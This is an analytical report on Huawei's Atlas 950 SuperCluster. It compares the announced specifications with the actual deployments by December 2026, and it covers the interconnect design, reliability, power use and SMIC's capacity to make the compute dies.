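# Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperCluster: the claims, the design and the chip supply

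## What Huawei announced, and what it had delivered by December 2026

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster is a computing system for training and running large AI models. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, announced it in Shanghai on 18 September 2025 and promised to put it on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. The full system would connect 524,288 of Huawei's own AI chips, with a claimed peak of 524 exaFLOPS, or 524 billion billion arithmetic operations per second. By early December 2026, Huawei had put much smaller machines of the same family into commercial use. The largest one publicly described had 1,024 chips.

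### Chips, SuperPoDs and SuperClusters

An AI chip is a processor that does a great many multiplications and additions at once. Those operations make up most of the work in training a model (adjusting its parameters on data) and in inference (running the finished model for users). The core of the chip is one or more dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a larger wafer. The research institute Epoch AI points out that people use "chip" for both a single die and the complete packaged device. Huawei counts complete devices, and each Ascend 950 reportedly holds two compute dies along with its memory. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed right beside the compute dies so that the processor isn't left idle waiting for data.

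Huawei makes two chips from the same Ascend 950 compute silicon. The Ascend 950PR has slower and cheaper memory, and Huawei intends it for recommendation systems and for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The SuperCluster uses the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei designed for training and for "decode", the stage in which a model generates its answer piece by piece. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second.

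Huawei rates the chip at 1 petaFLOPS (a million billion operations per second) when it works with 8-bit numbers (FP8). The rating doubles with 4-bit numbers (FP4), which are less precise. Both ratings are theoretical peaks. The headline figure for the whole cluster, in exaFLOPS (thousands of petaFLOPS), is the rating of one chip multiplied by the number of chips, so it can be calculated without running the system.

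The SuperPoD is the level between the chip and the cluster. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the speech that introduced the system, defined a SuperPoD as "a single logical machine, made up of multiple physical machines". It consists of rows of cabinets whose chips share a fast network and can access one another's memory. The Chinese press calls it a supernode. Huawei's protocol for the network is UnifiedBus, or Lingqu in Chinese. A SuperCluster joins many SuperPoDs over a second, slower network.

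| Level | Ascend 950DT chips | Claimed peak at FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 1 petaFLOPS |
| One compute cabinet | 64 | 64 petaFLOPS |
| Full Atlas 950 SuperPoD (128 compute and 32 network cabinets) | 8,192 | 8 exaFLOPS |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster (64 full SuperPoDs) | 524,288 | 524 exaFLOPS |

Huawei is building such a large system to make up for having slower chips. The makers of the fastest AI chips rely on the newest "process nodes", the generations of manufacturing technology that fit more transistors into the same area and use less power for each operation. US sanctions bar Huawei from the advanced nodes of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and from the TSMC packaging lines that Nvidia uses to mount memory beside its processors, as Tom's Hardware explained in its report on Huawei's chip plans. That leaves Huawei with what factories in mainland China can make. Xu said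 that, without advanced nodes, the company had decided to look for its breakthroughs in "combining chips". Many slower chips can replace a few very fast ones, provided that the network connects them well enough and manufacturers can make enough of them.

### What Eric Xu promised

Eric Xu, Huawei's deputy chairman and at the time its rotating chairman, gave the speech at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference. He said the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would consist of 64 SuperPoDs, with a total of more than 520,000 Ascend 950DT chips in over 10,000 cabinets, and would deliver 524 exaFLOPS at FP8. A single SuperPoD takes up about 1,000 square metres, so 64 would need about 64,000 square metres, roughly nine football pitches.

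In the published text of his speech, Xu said that the SuperPoD and the SuperCluster would both go on the market in the fourth quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that the Atlas 950 would debut in the fourth quarter of "this year", which was a year too early. The short press release that Huawei (2025) published on the day of the speech gave no sale date, which may have contributed to the error.

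According to Xu's text, the Ascend 950DT chip was itself due in the fourth quarter of 2026, so on Huawei's own schedule the chip, the 8,192-chip machine and the half-million-chip cluster would all become available within the same three months. A company that starts selling a chip in October does not normally have half a million of them installed in one building by December. Huawei's promise is easier to believe as a promise to accept orders, and the words "go on the market" commit the company to little more than that. The speech covered only offering the cluster for sale, not whether anyone would have built one or whether enough chips would exist for it.

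Huawei launched the predecessor, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, in March 2025 with up to 384 of the older Ascend 910C chips. By the time of the speech, it had deployed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers. The new SuperPoD was to have more than 20 times as many chips.

### From the trade fair to the data centre

At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in March 2026, Huawei still presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD as a system that connects up to 8,192 chips, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei Unveils Atlas 950 and TaiShan 950 SuperPoD at MWC Barcelona 2026* (2026). The first signs of large demand came in early April, when the news site The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders for hundreds of thousands of Huawei's upcoming chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). The orders were spread over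 several buyers, and the report did not tie them to a SuperCluster.

The public first saw a real Atlas 950 SuperPoD on 17 July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It had 16 compute cabinets with 1,024 chips and a peak of 1 exaFLOPS at FP8, according to 凤凰网's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. That is one eighth of the full SuperPoD in Xu's speech, and 512 such machines would be needed to match the chip count of one SuperCluster. 凤凰网 also said the design can grow to 8,192 chips for a SuperPoD and 500,000 for a SuperCluster. It then described the SuperCluster as one of the world's top AI clusters "at present", which implies that it was already installed when it was still a design.

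In *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒*, the business reporter 李 (2026) gave the same specifications from the stand. Neither account makes clear whether the cards on show were the 950DT or the 950PR. 李 also reported a market rumour that South Korean cloud companies had secured a first batch of 2,000 Ascend 950 chips, but noted that no official source had confirmed it.

Two months later, on 17 September, David Wang, by then Huawei's rotating chairman, told Huawei Connect 2026 that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale. In the speech as reproduced in 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), he gave a count of more than 1,000 SuperPoDs for the older Ascend 910C but none for the 950. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) attributes the thousand deployments to the Ascend 950, but TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) attributes them to the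 910C, as 财经网 does.

Over eighteen months, Huawei had delivered about a thousand of the older machines to customers in telecoms, finance, manufacturing and several other industries. Even if every one had the maximum of 384 chips, together they would hold about 384,000, fewer than a single Atlas 950 SuperCluster requires.

The best-documented Ascend 950 product is a cloud service that lets customers rent computing power on Huawei's hardware. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that it uses clusters of 1,024 chips, with the same 1 exaFLOPS at FP8 as the July machine. Huawei opened the service on schedule, in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). By Huawei's own design figures, the service can sustain a training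 run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. Recovery matters because the more chips a job uses, the more often one of them fails.

ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the South China Morning Post, mentions two physical sites. In September, Huawei and the Shanghai branch of the state operator China Telecom started up a liquid-cooled Ascend 950DT cluster with room for up to 1,024 chips. The 950DT therefore reached at least one site slightly ahead of the date Xu had given.

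The other site, in Shantou on the coast of Guangdong province, began work in November and cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million). It is at a landing station for China Telecom's submarine cables. Foreign users send requests by cable, the chips process them in China, and the answers go back, a business that Chinese officials and companies now call "token export". ServerNews gave no chip count for Shantou. It called the site the first cluster of Ascend 950DT chips, which contradicts its own account of Shanghai. Shantou appears to be the first such cluster for customers abroad.

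### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 chips

The biggest known plan for the Ascend 950DT comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V4 models. In early September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) summarised the report and stressed that this was a plan, not a completed deployment. DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

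The order would amount to about 31% of the chips in one Atlas 950 SuperCluster, or close to 20 full SuperPoDs. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, even though Huawei designed the 950DT partly for training. A training run on 160,000 chips would test the whole network, because all the chips would have to exchange results continually. For inference, an operator can divide the chips into many separate groups, each serving different users. 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), a Chinese trade report, described DeepSeek and Huawei jointly specifying a SuperPoD for long texts that could expand into clusters of roughly ten thousand chips. If that is correct, the site could hold 160,000 chips without joining them into one machine. The order would then show that Huawei can supply chips in such numbers, but it would not test the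 SuperCluster's network.

Filling the order could take more than a year, Outlook Business reported, citing Bloomberg, because Huawei has other customers to supply and can make only a limited number of 950DTs in 2026, chiefly because advanced memory is scarce. The building is not ready either. Bloomberg had described a site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, some 350 kilometres from Beijing. The 160,000 chips would fill only part of it. *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, in The Energy Mag, gave the end of 2027 for the start of partial operation, while The Next Web allowed for early 2028. Chips ordered in late 2026 and delivered over a year or more would therefore arrive at about the time the first halls open.

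DeepSeek said a shortage of high-end computing power was limiting the capacity of its V4-Pro service, and it expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 SuperPoDs arrived in volume, according to 电脑商情在线.

### A faster successor in a smaller cabinet row

If Huawei keeps to its new schedule, anyone who waits a year for Ascend 950DTs will by then be able to buy something better. In 2025 Xu had scheduled the next chip, the Ascend 960, for the fourth quarter of 2027, with twice the computing power and memory. In September 2026 Wang split it into two versions and brought both forward. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the Ascend 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. 凤凰网's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：公司AI战略核心是算力，坚持硬件变现* (2026) lists two machines to follow, an air-cooled Atlas 860 in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled Atlas 960 in the third.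 董 puts each a quarter later, but 王's *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* (2026) also gives the third quarter for the liquid-cooled model, so the earlier dates are more likely. The Ascend 970 and 980 are to follow in 2028 and 2029.

The SuperPoD changed as well. In 2025, Xu had announced an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets and a peak of 30 exaFLOPS at FP8. Wang instead unveiled the Atlas 960E, with up to 4,096 chips and 8 exaFLOPS, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a repost of Huawei's own release. That matches the peak promised for a full Atlas 950 SuperPoD with half the chips. Huawei says it can link 960E machines into clusters of 512,000 chips, or up to a million with a different wiring scheme, which is close to what Xu had promised for the Atlas 960 SuperCluster. Because the 960E is smaller than the planned 960, a cluster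 of a given size will need more SuperPoDs.

Huawei has not said publicly whether the 4,096-chip machine replaces the 15,488-chip one or whether it will sell both. Its release does not mention the larger design, and the letter E could mark one variant among several. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026), published on the day of Wang's speech, still reported 15,488 chips, 220 racks and 2,200 square metres. These are exactly Xu's numbers from the year before, so Jin may well have carried them over, and they are weak evidence that the larger machine survives. The new release dates are all for the smaller one. Most likely, Huawei will sell the 4,096-chip SuperPoD in 2027 and has postponed the larger design or quietly dropped it.

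### Where the full-size machines are

The same September announcements cast doubt on the full-size, 8,192-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the unit from which Huawei meant to assemble the SuperCluster. 王 reported Huawei's claim that its new 4,096-chip machine is the largest SuperPoD in the industry, which Huawei could hardly say while it had an 8,192-chip machine on sale. 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, wrote for the state news agency Xinhua that the maximum had risen to 4,096 chips from 1,024 in the previous generation, meaning the Atlas 950. In July, Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026), in *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, had already listed "the industry's largest 1024-card supernode" among the Atlas 950's selling points. The figure of 8,192 still appears in descriptions of what the architecture allows, but every Ascend 950 machine or service with a published chip count has 1,024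 chips or fewer.

No English-language news report up to early December 2026 appears to name a customer, site or order for a complete Atlas 950 SuperCluster, or to describe a working SuperPoD with all 8,192 chips. None of the headlines in Huawei's list of announcements from its 2026 conference mentions a SuperCluster that has been built or ordered. Large Chinese buyers may still have deals that only the Chinese press has covered or that they have kept private. But it would be odd for Huawei not to publicize the sale of what Xu had called the world's most powerful computing cluster.

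Huawei has until 31 December, the end of the fourth quarter, to meet its date, and it could technically do so by accepting an order that day. But the cluster Xu described requires 64 SuperPoDs, each of a size that Huawei has not publicly shown.

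## How the chips are connected, and what 524 exaFLOPS means

Huawei's design scales from one cabinet to more than ten thousand, and the 1,024-chip machines it now sells fall between the two. The full cluster would reach 524 exaFLOPS only if every chip in those cabinets worked at full speed at once. How close a real cluster could come depends heavily on the network, because a chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data from another chip.

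### From one cabinet to half a million chips

A compute cabinet holds 64 Ascend chips and 16 ordinary processors (CPUs). The boards inside plug directly into one another, so signals travel between them electrically, without cables. Signals between cabinets travel through optical fibre, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, an account of the machine shown in Shanghai in July. Copper can carry enough data, but Xu said it connects two cabinets at most. Huawei claims its optical links reach more than 200 metres.

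Sixteen cabinets hold a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups make a full SuperPoD. Each SuperPoD also has 32 communications cabinets, so the 64 SuperPoDs in a SuperCluster take up 10,240 cabinets in total.

Huawei's engineers had described the layout six months before Xu's speech, in the paper *UB-Mesh* (2025). In a conventional "Clos" network, layers of switches can give every chip the same bandwidth to every other chip, which is versatile but expensive. In the conference talk *UB-mesh* (2025), Liao, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, showed the network of a large Clos system costing more than its computing parts. Huawei's mesh gives each chip plenty of direct bandwidth to its neighbours and much less to distant chips. Liao said this cuts the cost of the network by a factor of five.

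Huawei's descriptions differ on how the cabinets are connected. In *UB-Mesh*, 16 cabinets link directly to one another in each of eight groups, and switches connect the groups. Liao's slides show all 128 cabinets attached to a single layer of switches. Huawei's launch release (2025) mentions direct links between cabinets, which fits the paper, but 陶 describes optical switches between the cabinets in Shanghai, which is closer to the slides. Huawei may have changed the wiring between the paper and the product. In both versions, a chip has its best connections inside its own cabinet.

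### UnifiedBus inside, Ethernet between

Ordinary data centres use one protocol between a processor and its cards, another between neighbouring AI chips and a third between servers. Converting between protocols takes time. Inside a SuperPoD, UnifiedBus is meant to replace them all. Any port can connect to any type of device, and a chip can read or write memory in another cabinet with the same kind of instruction it uses for its own memory.

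This helps most with small messages. Servers usually reach each other's memory through remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the other server's CPU. *OpenURMA* (Li, 2026), a paper on an independent open implementation of UnifiedBus, traces RDMA's bottleneck to the network card. The card must keep a record for every pairing of an application with a remote endpoint, and these records can take up hundreds of megabytes. A 64-byte operation must also cross the connection between card and processor four times, which makes the delay about ten times that of the wire itself. UnifiedBus changes the arrangement that causes both problems. Huawei published the version 2.0 specification on the day of Xu's speech, and Li's work suggests that it is detailed enough for an outsider to build from.

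Epoch AI notes that even with one protocol, Huawei uses different links and switches at different distances, and that its current systems keep separate networks for some kinds of traffic.

Customers can connect SuperPoDs to each other with either RoCE or UBoE. RoCE is the established way to run RDMA over Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard. UBoE, or UnifiedBus over Ethernet, is Huawei's alternative. *UnifiedBus over Ethernet (UBoE)* (Li, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), a July 2026 draft by three Huawei engineers for the internet's standards body, describes how it works. The sender keeps the upper layers of a UnifiedBus message, which describe the memory operation and manage its delivery. It replaces the lower layers with standard internet addressing and Ethernet, so existing switches can forward the message without supporting UnifiedBus. A converter at the other end can rebuild the original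 format. If there is a converter at only one end, some of the UnifiedBus routing information is lost. UBoE does not support UnifiedBus's "compact" transport mode.

Xu recommended UBoE because, he said, it has lower latency (delay) than RoCE, is more reliable and needs fewer switches and optical modules. He gave no figures for these advantages or for the bandwidth between SuperPoDs. Without the bandwidth figure, outsiders cannot estimate how well 64 SuperPoDs would work together on one training run.

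### Where the 524 exaFLOPS come from

The 524 exaFLOPS figure is the peak speed of one chip, 1 petaFLOPS, multiplied by 524,288 chips. It does not depend on the speed of the network between them.

Huawei reached its bandwidth figure in the same way. Each chip has 2 terabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth, and multiplying that by 8,192 chips gives the 16 petabytes per second that Xu compared with the peak traffic of the whole internet. Epoch AI thinks the 2 terabytes probably count both directions, which would mean 1 terabyte per second each way.

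To compare systems built from different chips, Epoch AI divides each system's peak performance by that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and reaches 1.979 petaFLOPS at the same precision. By this measure the SuperCluster equals about 265,000 H100s. The conversion somewhat understates Huawei's system because it leaves out memory. The 950DT's memory bandwidth is comparable to the H100's, so for work that depends mainly on reading memory quickly, such as generating text, half a million Ascends could perform more like half a million H100s.

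### Colossus and the Nvidia rack

Xu promised "2.5 times more processing units and 1.3 times more computing power" than Colossus, a cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI that Xu called the world's largest. If he meant 2.5 times as many, Colossus would have had about 210,000 processors and 403 exaFLOPS, or 1.9 petaFLOPS per processor. That is nearly the H100's rating, so the comparison fits a Colossus with roughly 200,000 H100-class chips in 2025.

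It makes much less sense for the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips this year, with the combined peak performance of 23 million H100s. On average, each chip matches almost four H100s, so about 68,000 of them would equal the SuperCluster on paper. That is a little over 1% of Nvidia's output for the year, and it would be surprising if no customer had put that many into one cluster. Xu said that the SuperCluster would "unequivocally" be the most powerful in the world, but that would very probably be wrong even if Huawei finished one this month.

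Planned sites are larger still. Epoch AI's table of AI supercomputers lists a later phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, some 75 times the SuperCluster. That figure is a very rough estimate based on the campus's stated power capacity, and both the campus and the SuperCluster are plans.

Xu also compared a single SuperPoD with Nvidia's NVL144, saying that the SuperPoD would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. But the NVL144 is one rack, while a SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets. The processor counts also use different units. Huawei's 8,192 processors are packages, while the 144 in Nvidia's name counted dies. Nvidia has since renamed the system NVL72, after its 72 complete packages. The table repeats the comparison in the same units, with Nvidia's peak computing power calculated from Xu's 6.7 ratio.

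| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Nvidia NVL144 (now NVL72) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at FP8 | 8.2 exaFLOPS | about 1.2 exaFLOPS |
| Cabinets | 160 | 1 |
| Peak per cabinet | 51 petaFLOPS | about 1,200 petaFLOPS |
| Packaged chips | 8,192 | 72 |
| Peak per packaged chip | 1 petaFLOPS | about 17 petaFLOPS |

Nvidia's peak performance is about 17 times Huawei's per chip and 23 times per cabinet. The per-cabinet ratio falls to about 19 if Huawei's communications cabinets are excluded. Seven Nvidia racks would slightly exceed the peak performance of a full SuperPoD.

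Those seven racks would lack a fast network joining all of their chips, and this is the better argument for Huawei's design. Nvidia's fastest network joins at most 72 chips. Huawei's joins many more, but so does Google's, which according to Epoch AI links pods of 9,216 of its own Ironwood chips with yet another wiring scheme.

### Bandwidth falls with distance

Nvidia's current rack has a non-blocking network, meaning that each of its 72 chips can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others even when all of them transmit at once. Huawei's older 384-chip system is also non-blocking, at about 400 gigabytes per second per chip. Epoch AI says that Huawei can't do this for 8,192 chips. An Ascend 950 can send 1 terabyte per second into the network, but a message to the far end of the hall may have to pass through several shared and congested links.

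Unlike Epoch AI, Huawei's launch release says that up to 8,192 chips connect "without convergence", which normally means that the network doesn't narrow anywhere. Liao's slides support Epoch AI's account, describing the mesh as having "diminished remote bandwidth" and less capacity at each successive level.

The slides also allow a rough estimate of the loss. They show 128 switches marked "100T", which usually means 100 terabits per second. Their combined capacity, divided among 8,192 chips, gives each chip about 200 gigabytes per second for traffic beyond its own cabinet, a fifth of what it can send. Huawei's phrase may mean only that the network does not narrow further after that point. An Nvidia chip's bandwidth drops from 900 gigabytes per second within its rack to 100 outside it. If Huawei has built the product as Liao drew it, an Ascend chip would have twice the Nvidia chip's bandwidth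 to distant chips, and much less arithmetic to supply with data.

Huawei could settle the matter by publishing the bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. Epoch AI points out that Huawei gives neither this figure nor the bandwidth between individual pairs of chips.

Huawei's engineers argue that bandwidth between distant chips matters little, because most traffic in AI training can stay between nearby ones. Liao gave the example of a model with about 2 trillion parameters, trained on texts of a million tokens (word fragments). Exchanges between chips that split the arithmetic of a layer and between chips that split a long text together made up 99% of the data sent, and operators can place those chips close together. Exchanges between separate copies of the model, which are the most natural traffic to send between SuperPoDs, made up only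 0.4%. But the million-token texts make this example favourable to Huawei's argument, since longer texts add to the traffic between nearby chips and not to the updates that the copies exchange.

*UB-Mesh* reported more than 95% "linearity" in training, meaning that a system with many times more chips achieves more than 95% of the ideal speed-up. The result came from Huawei's own simulator. It supports the design but cannot show the faults and delays of a real installation.

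Mixture-of-experts models could benefit from a very large SuperPoD. Such a model consists of many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves fewer for each chip to store and run, which partly makes up for the chip's lower speed. Epoch AI cites Huawei's figure that 96% of the messages in this arrangement are two bytes long. For messages that small, the number a chip can send per second matters more than the link's bandwidth. The approach still requires software that keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips.

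Xu promised a latency of 2.1 microseconds between chips in different cabinets, compared with about 3 for existing technology. In 2.1 microseconds, a chip at its peak rate could do two billion operations. For the 1,024-chip machine in Shanghai, 陶 gives 3 microseconds for the round trip. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) also gives 3 microseconds overall, with 200 nanoseconds for a single hop. Xu did not say whether his figure was for one direction or both. If he meant one direction, the Shanghai machine is faster than what Huawei promised for the full system. If he meant the round trip, it is slower, despite being an eighth of the size.

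### Keeping the machine running

Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days, almost eight a day, when it trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips, according to 陶. At the same rate per chip, a job on all 524,288 Ascends would be interrupted about 250 times a day, or once every six minutes. Huawei's cloud service allows up to ten minutes for recovery, so such a job would make little progress. Huawei would have to prevent most of these interruptions or keep the job running through them.

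Optical links are a particular weakness. A chip that reads remote memory as if it were its own may crash if the data does not arrive, and Liao warned that a link flicker of more than 100 milliseconds can cause this. He reported 3.9 flickers a day in a 512-chip system. If flickers increase in proportion to the number of chips, a SuperCluster would have about 4,000 a day.

Huawei deals with this by duplicating the links. Its equipment detects a fault within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another optical path, which should be fast enough to avoid disrupting the running program. Xu said that this and other changes had made the optical connections 100 times more reliable. If that improvement applied fully to the flickers, about 40 a day would remain across the SuperCluster. Each cabinet in the *UB-Mesh* design also has a 65th chip that can take over when one of the other 64 fails.

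*UB-Mesh* estimated that, with these measures, an 8,192-chip system would average 98.5 hours between network failures. The estimate excludes failures of the chips and their memory. Sixty-four such systems would have a network failure about every hour and a half, not counting failures in the equipment that joins them. A training run could survive that if it saved its progress often and restarted quickly. Liao set a more ambitious goal of raising uninterrupted service from an hour to a month, but presented no system that had achieved it.

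### Software and results so far

Good software can reduce the time chips spend waiting. In an example from Epoch AI, changing the inference software on the same Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, which the leading AI companies have used for years.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. That failure involved older chips, and the Ascend 950 supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's. Huawei has also opened CANN's source code. 陶 counts 67 projects and more than 3,500 active developers a month, which is a sign of interest but little evidence of how well the software runs. Chinese AI companies now have a strong reason to improve it, since US export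 controls limit their access to Nvidia's chips.

Huawei's performance figures for the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD are forecasts. In 2025, Xu said it would process 4.91 million tokens per second in training, 17 times as many as the older 384-chip system, but with 21 times as many chips. His figures imply that training throughput per chip would fall by a fifth, from about 750 tokens per second to 600. This may be partly because the new chip has smaller compute dies and partly because of losses in the larger network. For inference, Xu forecast 19.6 million tokens per second, about 24% more per chip than the older system, helped by the new 4-bit format. He did not name the model or give the conditions for either forecast.

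Independent measurements of a large Ascend 950 system would be more useful than any of these numbers. Epoch AI finds that the results from production work are not enough to conclude that Huawei's networking makes up for its weaker chips.

### Power

Huawei does not appear to have published a power figure for the full SuperPoD or the SuperCluster. The closest figure is the 100-kilowatt power supply listed on its product page, apparently for one 64-chip cabinet. At that rating, the 128 compute cabinets of a SuperPoD would need up to 12.8 megawatts, and those of a SuperCluster about 820 megawatts. These figures are based on the capacity of the power supplies, so actual consumption could be lower, but they leave out the communications cabinets and the cooling plant.

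By the same method, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would need about 250 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the capacity planned for its site in Inner Mongolia. A complete SuperCluster would need most or all of that capacity.

Nvidia budgets up to 227 kilowatts for each rack of its Vera Rubin generation, which Xu chose for comparison. About 440 of these racks would match the SuperCluster's peak performance and need about 100 megawatts, an eighth of the SuperCluster's total. A buyer in China who cannot get Nvidia's chips may accept the higher power use if the site has enough electricity.

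## Whether SMIC can make enough compute dies

Each Ascend 950DT reportedly holds two compute dies, so one SuperCluster needs 1,048,576 working dies. Huawei designs the dies but depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, to produce them. SMIC could probably make that many in a few months if Huawei gave the cluster priority over its other products. The exact time is uncertain because estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of three.

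### Printing fine lines with coarse light

To make a die, a factory projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer, etches the pattern into the surface and repeats this for dozens of layers. The leading factories print the finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose 193-nanometre wavelength is too long to print such layers in one exposure.

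SMIC gets around this with multi-patterning. In the simplest version, the factory divides a layer's pattern among several masks and exposes the wafer once through each. For the finest lines, it prints a row of temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the temporary lines. The film left from the two sides of each one forms twice as many lines at half the spacing. A second round doubles the number again.

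For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor that SMIC had made with N+3, its most advanced process. The silicon ridges that form the transistors were about 32 nanometres apart. This is consistent with using DUV to print lines 128 nanometres apart, then reducing the spacing to a quarter with two rounds of doubling. The finest wiring also appeared to need two rounds, while TSMC's comparable N6 process needs only one. Every extra round adds steps and cost, and makes it harder to align each layer with the one below.

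*华为43%，寒武11%*, a July 2026 column on the Chinese business site TMTPost, says SMIC takes two to three times as long as TSMC to process a wafer and spends 40% to 50% more on it. The column gives no source for either figure.

N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6. Epoch AI puts TSMC's N3P, the process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 224 million. A Chinese designer therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. SMIC can't easily close this gap without advanced lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make any until after 2030. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million, but it would probably need two rounds of pattern doubling in more of its layers.

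The controls have limited the number of wafers SMIC can process less. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML's NXT:1980, one of the DUV machines China could still buy, can make 7 nm-class chips. They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US equipment rules six months late or never, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile. According to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about another route for getting equipment. Two Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, reportedly bought the kind SMIC needed after telling US suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm.

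### Why Huawei shrank the dies

TSMC was a second source of dies for Huawei's previous chips. Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo, for roughly $500 million. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the dies were enough for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 1.05 million 910Cs.

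Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by about the middle of 2026. Any leftover dies could not be used in the Ascend 950, which has a new design. Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and it has made the dies smaller. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each.

Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are scattered fairly evenly over a wafer, so a larger die is more likely to contain one, and yield falls exponentially as die area grows. In Epoch AI's example, a process that yields 70% for a 137 mm² phone die would yield 12% for an 800 mm² die.

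The same formula gives a yield of 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. Since more of the smaller 950 dies also fit on a wafer, SMIC would get about 50 good ones per wafer, compared with 14 of the 910C's. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, could give Chinese companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

### The wafers for one cluster

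A wafer 300 millimetres across has the area of 177 dies of 400 square millimetres, but only about 143 fit because rectangular dies leave gaps at the round edge. With no defects, one SuperCluster would take about 7,300 wafers. The table shows the number of wafers needed at three assumed yields. The last column adds a 20% loss in packaging, the rate Epoch AI assumed for earlier Ascend chips.

| Assumed die yield | Wafers before packaging losses | Wafers with 20% packaging loss |
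|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24,400 | 30,600 |
| 50% | 14,700 | 18,300 |
| 70% | 10,500 | 13,100 |

Neither SMIC nor Huawei appears to have published a yield for the Ascend 950, and most outside estimates are for older chips. In November 2024, Reuters' sources put the yield at 50% for the 910B and 20% for the 910C, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). The 910C consists of two 910B dies, so the figures are compatible if the 20% counts finished chips. If each die has a 50% chance of working, both work in 25% of pairs, and losing a fifth of those in packaging would leave 20%.

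TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported that the bank Mizuho estimated a yield of about 30% for the 910C in 2025. Morgan Stanley gave the same figure for the 910B and expected it to reach 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The TMTPost column puts SMIC's 2025 yield at just over 50%, again without a source.

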